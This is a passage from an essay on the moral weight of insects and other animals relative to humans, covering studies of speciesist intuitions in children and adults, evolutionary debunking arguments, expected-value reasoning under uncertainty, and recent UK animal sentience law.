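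Later studies in the series found that many participants think members of every species should put their own kind first. This intuition is about loyalty. Parents may save their own child before two strangers without believing that the strangers matter less, and people might likewise be allowed to favour humanity even if insects had a greater total moral claim. Other participants, however, seemed to think that humans are more valuable in an absolute sense.

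*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a starker test. A virus threatens 100 individuals, and the only way to develop a vaccine is to infect and kill ten healthy individuals of the same kind. One group of participants considered puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain, and the other considered patients in a persistent vegetative state who could no longer feel anything. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), killing the puppies was rated 3.80 on average and killing the patients 3.10. Suffering can't explain why participants objected more to killing the patients. One could defend their judgment by saying that a person has a right to life that doesn't depend on feeling, but that would mean sentience isn't the only thing that matters.

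People's moral views about animals and their estimates of how much animals can suffer also tend to go together. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) gave 905 people the vaccine dilemma with either humans or one of five animal species as the victims. Among those who considered animals, people with more speciesist attitudes thought the animals were less capable of suffering (a correlation of −0.40). A biased moral view may lead people to play down animals' suffering, or low estimates of that suffering may lead to the moral view.

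### Children and adults

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) told participants that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. The main study included 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults. With one person on one boat and 100 dogs on the other, 71 percent of the children chose to save the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults chose to save the person. With one person and one dog, 35 percent of the children chose the person, 28 percent chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85 percent chose the person and 8 percent chose the dog.

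The adults preferred humans over animals much more strongly than the children did. Different beliefs about suffering don't seem to explain this, because both groups gave similar ratings of how much dogs, pigs and people can feel. A smaller second study asked what a man who always does the right thing would do, and the pattern was much the same. The children's preference for humans didn't grow with age, which suggests that the stronger adult preference develops after the age of nine.

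In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tested whether children simply care less about intelligence. In their story, a magical snowfall had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less clever, without changing how much any of them could feel. The table shows the share of participants who saved the human minus the share who saved the monkeys, in percentage points, so a negative number means that more participants saved the monkeys.

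| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or one monkey, both very clever | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| One person or one monkey, neither clever | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
| A very clever person or a monkey cleverer than any human | 20 | −41 | 9 | −45 |
| One person or five monkeys, all very clever | – | – | −16 | −37 |
| One person or five monkeys, none clever | – | – | −1 | −24 |

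Children favoured humans less than adults did even when the human and the monkey were equally clever. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) had found a similar difference between children and adults in Poland. When there were five monkeys, the Spanish adults were almost evenly split and no longer differed significantly from the children.

The studies show that adults' strong preference for humans over animals isn't fixed from birth, but they can't show which age group is right. A view people learn late can still be correct, as arithmetic is. Children's views also have causes, such as pets and picture books. In the main study by Wilks and colleagues, children who spent time with dogs valued dogs more than other children did. The Spanish children also showed no reliable preference for saving five less clever people over one very clever person, while the adults clearly favoured the five, and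 few people would take that as a sign of children's moral insight.

### Debunking the preference for humans

A debunking argument claims that the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth. For example, if your only reason for thinking it is noon is a clock, and you notice that the clock has stopped, you should be less confident that it is noon, although it may still be.

Kahane and Caviola set out an argument against the intuition that humans come first. The argument is that this intuition comes from attachment to our own species, group self-interest and discomfort about eating meat, none of which is a guide to moral truth. In one survey of 257 people, those with more speciesist attitudes were also more racist and sexist on average. Kahane and Caviola think the full argument goes too far, because the intuition has many causes and some may be morally relevant. They accept the weaker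 conclusion that any defensible moral gap between humans and other animals would be considerably smaller than most people believe.

Even if intuition exaggerates the gap in value between humans and animals, humanity might still outweigh all insects. The typical adult in the boat study valued a person at more than 100 dogs, while the children on average hardly favoured people over dogs. Nobody has measured the bias for insects, but suppose that this whole difference is bias, that it amounts to a factor of 100, and that the same correction applies to bees. Someone whose intuition gives a bee a trillionth of a human's weight should then raise the figure to one ten-billionth. At that weight, all 10¹⁹ insects would count for a billion people, an eighth of humanity. Starting from a hundred-billionth would instead put insects slightly ahead.

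Peter Singer used brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues in a broader debunking argument in 2005. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Greene found that dilemmas like the footbridge case produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Singer suggested that the emotional reaction to pushing evolved when people could only hurt each other at close range, and that closeness has no moral importance. He would therefore discard the reaction and keep the judgement that five deaths are worse than one.

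The philosopher Selim Berker objected that this argument barely depends on the brain scans. It depends on the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant, which is itself an intuition. The argument against putting humans first likewise depends on an intuition, namely that species is morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks that people owe special loyalty to other humans will reject that assumption.

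### Whether debunking spreads to the premises

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies the reasoning to values in general. Natural selection shaped what people care about, because ancestors who valued their own survival and their children's left more descendants. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people to them. Street concludes that there are no such truths. Her conclusion doesn't help the case for insects. If value depends on what people would value after reflection, someone who still put humanity first after reflecting fully would not be mistaken.

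In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Kahane warned that people who use these arguments against selected moral beliefs may be unable to stop them from undermining others. Evolution can explain why people think pain is bad at least as easily as it explains why they favour their own group, since animals that didn't mind injury would have died out. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that humans come first, it seems to discredit the belief that pain is bad too, and without that belief insects have no claim based on their suffering.

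Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that some moral beliefs escape evolutionary debunking. Natural selection can explain why people care about relatives and partners, but it can hardly explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, which they attribute to reason. They also argue that people know pain is bad from feeling it, however evolution produced the feeling. Both replies have some force, but the second works best for one's own pain. A person who feels a burn learns that burns are bad for her, but she doesn't learn that a million tiny burns in a million insects are together worse than hers.

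| Intuition | What might discredit it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Agony is bad, whoever feels it | Evolution makes animals avoid pain whether or not it is truly bad | Anyone in agony seems to know directly that it is bad |
| Equal pains count equally | Philosophers may like it for its simplicity | It often goes against the interests of those who accept it |
| More beings in the same pain is proportionately worse | People form it by thinking about small numbers | A bee's pain doesn't seem to matter less because other bees are in pain |
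| A human outweighs any number of bees | Self-interest, loyalty to the species and numbers nobody can picture | Almost everyone shares it |

The first two intuitions are better supported than the last. The third isn't clearly better supported than the last, because both involve numbers far beyond anyone's experience.

Huemer proposes trusting some kinds of intuition more than others. He thinks reactions to particular cases are especially open to emotion and cultural bias. People may accept a broad principle because it fits the typical examples, and overlook the exceptions. He most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, such as transitivity, which limit how evaluations can fit together but don't evaluate anything themselves. His proposal supports the argument about insects less than one might expect, because the first three intuitions in the table all make claims about what matters, and so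 can go wrong in the same way as broad principles.

Another test is whether different groups of people share an intuition. Early experiments suggested that philosophical intuitions vary widely between cultures, but several of those differences disappeared when other researchers repeated the work. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has since reviewed many such experiments and found intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Wilks and colleagues cite a worldwide study of what people think driverless cars should do in an unavoidable crash. People's two strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. These two widely shared intuitions conflict in the argument about insects.

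Agreement across countries makes it less likely that an intuition is just a product of local culture. It is weaker evidence against a bias that all the respondents might share because they are human. The experiments can't measure how large such a bias is, because nobody can compare people's reactions with those they would have if insects really did matter more.

### Numbers too large to picture

People's answers sometimes barely change with the number of animals at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the survey described even 200,000 as only about 2 percent of the birds, which may have made the three cases seem alike.

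The number of insects is far harder to picture than the number of birds. Counting all 10¹⁹ insects at one per second would take about 23 times the age of the universe. The philosopher John Broome argues that nobody's intuitions about very large numbers deserve trust. Someone who says that 10¹⁹ bees can't matter more than one person is probably imagining a far smaller number, such as a large swarm.

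In one of the surveys Kahane and Caviola describe, 84 percent of participants said it would never be right to kill ten humans to save pigs, however many pigs there were. But 47 percent said the same about killing ten humans to save other humans. For many people, then, the answer reflects a rule against killing rather than a view about how much pigs matter. In the choice between boats, which involves no killing, five monkeys were enough to divide the Spanish adults.

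A series of small comparisons can replace the one that nobody can picture. Suppose someone judges that two beings in pain are worse than one being whose pain is somewhat more intense, as long as each of the two feels at least 60 percent as much. She can apply the same judgement again, replacing each of the two with two more that feel 60 percent as much as it did. After 27 steps she has

2²⁷ ≈ 134 million beings, each with pain 0.6²⁷ ≈ one millionth as intense

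If she accepts every step and accepts that "worse than" is transitive, the combined pain of these beings is worse than the pain of the one she started with. Eight billion people would correspond to about 10¹⁸ such beings, and there are ten times that many insects.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have used similar chains to question transitivity, because they find each step more convincing than the end result. A less drastic response is to reject a step, perhaps the one where agony gives way to discomfort. The result also depends heavily on the rate of exchange. If she needs three beings instead of two to make up for each fall in intensity, 27 steps lead to 7.6 trillion beings for each person, or about 6 × 10²² for all of humanity, thousands of times more than the number of insects alive. She could then accept that some number of insects would outweigh humanity and still think that far fewer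 than that exist.

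## What follows for action

Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* and Sebo's *The Moral Circle* both argue that many animals may deserve far more consideration than people give them. So does the anthropologist Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025), which describes how different cultures treat animals, gods and machines. None of the three proposes anything drastic for the near future. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who review the books together, suspect that the books' arguments support going further than the books do.

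### The charge of retreat

Birch leaves the hard decisions to citizens' panels. To test this approach, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a visitor from space who knows human science and ethics and has instructions to err on the side of preventing harm. The visitor might rank human interests far lower than a panel of humans would. They also imagine a philosopher called Birch₁, who accepts all of Birch's principles, expects human panels to violate them, and recommends something much more radical. They think Birch₁ might have the stronger argument.

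It isn't clear that he does. To rank eight billion people below 10¹⁹ insects, the visitor needs a way to convert an insect's suffering into a person's. Birch denies that there is a good one, so Birch₁ has to add a premise that Birch rejects. Birch doesn't defend the status quo either, since he says that caution "requires many revisions to current practice".

Sebo is more open to the charge because he takes seriously the idea that welfare adds up across species. In *The Moral Circle*, he still puts people first to some extent, mainly because people have special relationships with one another and because many policies, such as ending factory farming, would benefit both humans and animals. He concludes that people should make at least some sacrifices for animals "while still meeting our own needs". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why meeting human needs should be a given if the interests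 of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. They compare Sebo's advice to telling a murderous slave owner to lynch and beat his slaves slightly less often.

The comparison assumes that ants suffer, which nobody knows, whereas a slave owner has every reason to know that his slaves do. But the reviewers are right that Sebo leaves a lot unsaid. He foresees a time when humans may have to "live primarily in service of others", and they wish he had described it. He doesn't say, for example, whether a few people in protective suits would tend a planet of flourishing microbes. He also doesn't say whether to save a human stranger or ten million ants.

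Keane ends by warning against moral activists and well-meaning reformers. The reviewers answer that a culture can thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for the animals, women or minorities in it.

In a September 2025 draft, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong took "no stand" on whether to accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles behind it. In the version published in April 2026, they say they disagree with each other but don't say who takes which side. They also acknowledge that the best arguments may all favor moderation. Whether the arguments do depends on whether the reasons for moderation are good and how long those reasons would continue to apply.

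### Reasons that better knowledge or greater power would remove

Nobody knows how to give quadrillions of ants better lives. Sebo distinguishes between knowing nothing and knowing very little about how our actions affect a population. We may be able to leave a population out of our decisions if we know nothing, but if we know a little, a large enough population can still determine what we should do.

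Suppose insects are 10 percent likely to be sentient, so that their expected total is a trillion human equivalents, and that some policy would sacrifice all eight billion people for their sake. Let *d* be the probability that the policy helps the insects, and suppose that otherwise it harms them just as much. If their full weight is at stake, the expected gain exceeds the human loss when

1 trillion × (2*d* − 1) > 8 billion

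which is true when *d* is above 0.504. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore have to be only slightly more confident than a coin toss. Ignorance protects humanity only while it is almost complete, or while the evidence is too vague to show which side of one half *d* is on.

Sebo accepts that ignorance, too, supports moderation only in present circumstances. The research on insect welfare that he favours would gradually reduce that ignorance and so remove one of his grounds for moderation.

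Sebo also argues that humans must look after themselves in order to look after anyone else. In *The Moral Circle* he says that our species is at an early stage of development, and so has "both a right and a duty to prioritize ourselves to an extent". This is a good reason to pay for food, schools and hospitals, and probably for enough pleasure to keep people willing to help, but not for luxuries. And if a hundred million people could do as much for insects as eight billion can, the argument would give no reason to sustain the rest. Sebo accepts that the argument won't always apply, and says that people might have a duty to devote most of their resources to other beings once they can do so sustainably.

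Special relationships would last longer, but they don't always favour humans. We have no family ties to a stranger in another country, and Sebo thinks harming someone can also give them a special claim on us. People harm insects constantly. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch 2026) reports that the number of insects found dead on British windscreens per mile has fallen by about 75 percent in twenty years, mainly because of habitat destruction and pesticides. By Sebo's standard, a farmer who sprays a field might have a special duty to the insects in it.

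### Reasons that would survive better science

Public opinion may matter for both practical and principled reasons. A government that put ants first would soon lose office, and readers may ignore a philosopher who asks too much, though these obstacles would disappear if people changed their minds. The principled reason is that people may have a right to a say in the laws they live under, whatever biologists discover. If they do, someone convinced by the argument about insects can campaign, donate and change her diet, but she can't force the sacrifice on everyone else.

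A vote doesn't show that the majority is right, and it gives a decision less legitimacy when those harmed have no vote. Slave owners could not have made slavery legitimate by voting for it among themselves. Still, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong admit that the obvious alternatives to citizens' panels are also unappealing: rule by politicians or scientists, a general vote, or doing nothing.

Dividing resources between moral outlooks is also a lasting reason for moderation. Biology cannot settle whether equal feelings count equally, so a donor who splits her budget between unitarianism and its rivals could keep doing so even after biologists had answered all her questions about ants. Sebo adds that even utilitarians should follow a mixed morality in practice, because promoting welfare sometimes requires respecting rights. His argument is more fragile than the donor's because it depends on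 rights continuing to promote welfare. Both arguments would still change current practice. Giving a tenth of a charitable budget to insects is modest compared with giving all of it, but it is far more than most donors now give.

Birch has looked for a principle that would allow people to protect human health by harming insects. Malaria nets carry insecticides, and one type introduced in 2022 cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they starve because they can't fly. If every insect had a robust right not to be harmed, using the nets would be wrong. But withdrawing them would lead to children's deaths, even if vaccines replaced them. Self-defence doesn't justify the nets, because each insect alone poses a negligible threat, and a farmer can't justify shooting a herd of hungry elephants by pointing out how many other elephants there are.

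Birch draws on Mahatma Gandhi's 1926 argument that a duty of care can override the duty not to harm, provided one is committed to nonviolence and has looked hard for a peaceful alternative. On this view, a mother may hang an insecticide-treated net over her child. Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, objects that this rule would also let her kill a million children to save her own. Birch replies that humans have so many peaceful ways to resolve conflicts with each other that they are unlikely ever to exhaust them, which is often not true of conflicts with insects. That helps in practice, but killing the million would still be wrong if the peaceful options did run out, and the reply doesn't explain why.

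In *Ethics for a tragic world*, O'Brien argues that Gandhi's view is unsuited to the problem of animal suffering. Birch largely accepts one of O'Brien's criticisms, that duties of care don't realistically extend beyond people we have personal or professional relationships with. The principle then covers the mother's net, but not so clearly a foreign donor who pays for ten thousand nets. Birch thinks Gandhi would have told the donor to join the community, and that the view condemns much of the modern industrial economy. He calls this "a bitter pill". So the principle would hold whatever we discover about insects, but it leads to its own radical conclusion.

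Birch makes a stronger point when he asks people to explain what they mean by reducing harm "as far as possible". Skanda Vale, a religious community in Wales that has practised nonviolence since 1973, gives its animals worming medicines that are highly toxic to dung beetles. Its members have presumably decided that a cow's health outweighs the harm to the beetles. Anyone who calls a proposal impractical has made a similar judgement and should be able to defend it.

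### Keeping options open

If most wild insects have miserable lives, draining a marsh might prevent a great deal of suffering. If their lives are good, it would destroy a great deal of happiness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the lives are bad. Over the next century, draining the marsh would prevent 100 units of misery if she is right and destroy 100 units of happiness if she is wrong. Draining it now has an expected value of

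0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

But suppose ten years of research would settle the question. She could then drain the marsh only if the lives turned out to be bad, which would prevent the remaining 90 units:

0.6 × 90 = 54

Waiting is much better, although it means ten more years of misery if the lives are bad. Draining the marsh at once would be better only if she were more than about 91 percent sure that they are bad. Even a 6 percent chance that the research gives a clear answer is enough to make waiting worthwhile, because if it failed, she could still drain the marsh ten years later, for an expected value of 18.

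The case changes if people could restore the marsh perfectly and at no cost. She could drain it now and refill it after ten years if she had been wrong, losing only 10 units:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56

Acting now would then be slightly better than waiting. Irreversible acts are a special case because someone who destroys a marsh can't use what she learns afterwards. If she waits, she can still act later. The calculation already includes any suffering that happens during the wait, which is also irreversible.

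Keeping options open has value whenever there is something left to learn, but it protects this marsh only temporarily. If research showed that the insects' lives were bad, the calculation would favour draining the marsh. Anyone who still objected would need another reason, such as the value of species or wild places.

Sacrificing humanity would be the most irreversible act, because nobody would be left to notice the mistake. A comment on a blog post by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong defends a principled conservatism that avoids "messing things up that are already good". This is a reason to be careful with marshes and people, but it doesn't justify keeping hens in cages, because cages are not good for hens.

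### How much certainty each demand requires

In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo asks people to extend "at least some moral consideration" to quintillions of beings. This requires less sacrifice than other demands because it is compatible with almost any policy. People can consider an insect's interests and still decide against the insect.

In the restaurant that boils a hundred crabs, stunning them was worth its price if the chef's credence in their sentience was above 0.1, and taking crab off the menu if it was above 0.5. Research can be worthwhile at a much lower credence. Suppose the chef has no stunner and a credence of 0.2, so that he should keep serving crab. A conclusive study would have a 20 percent chance of showing that crabs suffer. He would then drop them from the menu, preventing 100 units of harm at a cost of 50. The study is therefore worth

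0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10 units

for a single batch of crabs. If it cost only 1 unit, it would be worth buying at any credence between 0.02 and 0.98.

| Demand | Probability needed to maximise expected value | Birch's framework | Views on which no total can justify killing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 unit for a conclusive study | 0.02 that crabs are sentient | Suggestive evidence is enough | No objection |
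| Stun the crabs for 10 | 0.1 | A realistic possibility of sentience, if the cost is proportionate | No objection |
| Take crab off the menu for 50 | 0.5 | The same, but a panel may find the cost too high | Allowed, though forcing others to do it needs a stronger case |
| Drain a marsh for the insects' sake | 0.5 that their lives are bad, or 0.91 if research could settle it in ten years | Hard to call proportionate while the effect is so uncertain | Depends on what rights animals have |
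| Sacrifice humanity for insects | 0.0008 that insects are sentient, if the sacrifice would certainly help them | Presumably not permissible, whatever the benefit | No probability is enough |

In the expected value column, sacrificing humanity requires less confidence in sentience than buying a stunner does, because the number of insects grows so much faster than the size of the sacrifice. The restaurant case fits what most people assume, that a greater sacrifice requires greater certainty, but this case does not. Someone who wants the most extreme demands to require the most certainty can't rely on expected value alone. She has to appeal to rights, doubts about whether the sacrifice would help, the value of keeping options open, or a refusal to act on low probabilities, which has serious problems of its own.

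Rights give the firmest protection, but only if they are absolute. Many people think it can be permissible to kill one person when enough others would otherwise die. If insects' interests can count towards "enough", the number of insects could again justify killing a person.

The lower rows of the table are where the moral theories disagree most. Nearly all of them could support the study and the stunner.

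### What British law has done

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all vertebrates as sentient, along with octopuses, crabs and lobsters. Parliament included these invertebrates after the evidence review that Birch led. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the change, according to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*.

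Legal recognition of sentience has less practical effect than it sounds. The Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals' welfare, and ministers must reply in writing. The Act doesn't regulate how cooks kill crabs. *UK declares shellfish sentient but with “no direct impact” on industry*, an article by the campaign group Surge, attributes the quoted phrase to the animal welfare minister.

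Older laws define "animal" in different ways, as the Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026) sets out.

| Does the law cover them? | Fishes | Octopuses | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No |
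| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | No | No | No |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No | No |

A scientist can therefore carry out a painful experiment on a lobster without a licence or an ethical review. Slaughter rules mention invertebrates, but there is no guidance on what counts as avoidable suffering for them. The 2006 Act doesn't protect wild animals unless someone has caught or restrained them, or they have escaped from captivity. Yet zoo licensing law counts insects as animals, and the rules on veterinary medicines cover bees.

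The Animal Sentience Committee says these discrepancies can't be justified scientifically. It recommends applying the 2022 definition throughout and setting up a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience. But its chair told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that this opinion "does not constitute a formal report", so the government doesn't have to respond.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals sent ministers an open letter supporting both recommendations. Veit (2026) explains in *Open Letter to the UK Government* why he signed the letter. Ministers have the power to add insects to the Act, but no standing process determines when the evidence is strong enough to consider doing so. Octopuses and crabs were added through a one-off review commissioned by the government.

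The signatories want a rule for deciding when to look at the evidence on insect sentience, and don't ask ministers to declare insects sentient. Such a rule would cost little, could be changed later, and would be useful even if insects turned out not to be sentient. It is among the easiest proposals on behalf of insects to justify under uncertainty.

Timing also matters, because a precaution is usually less disruptive before an industry exists. On 8 October 2026, a group of campaigning organisations wrote to the European Commission to request a preventive ban on octopus farming. The letter, CIWF's *NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming* (2026), argues that better regulation would not solve the problem because octopuses are too solitary and too aggressive when crowded. A ban passed before any farms open puts nobody out of work, and legislators could repeal it if the evidence changed. It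 is too late to act before insect farming begins. Birch cites an estimate that farms already kill more than a trillion insects a year, and the larger the industry becomes, the more disruptive any later restriction will be.
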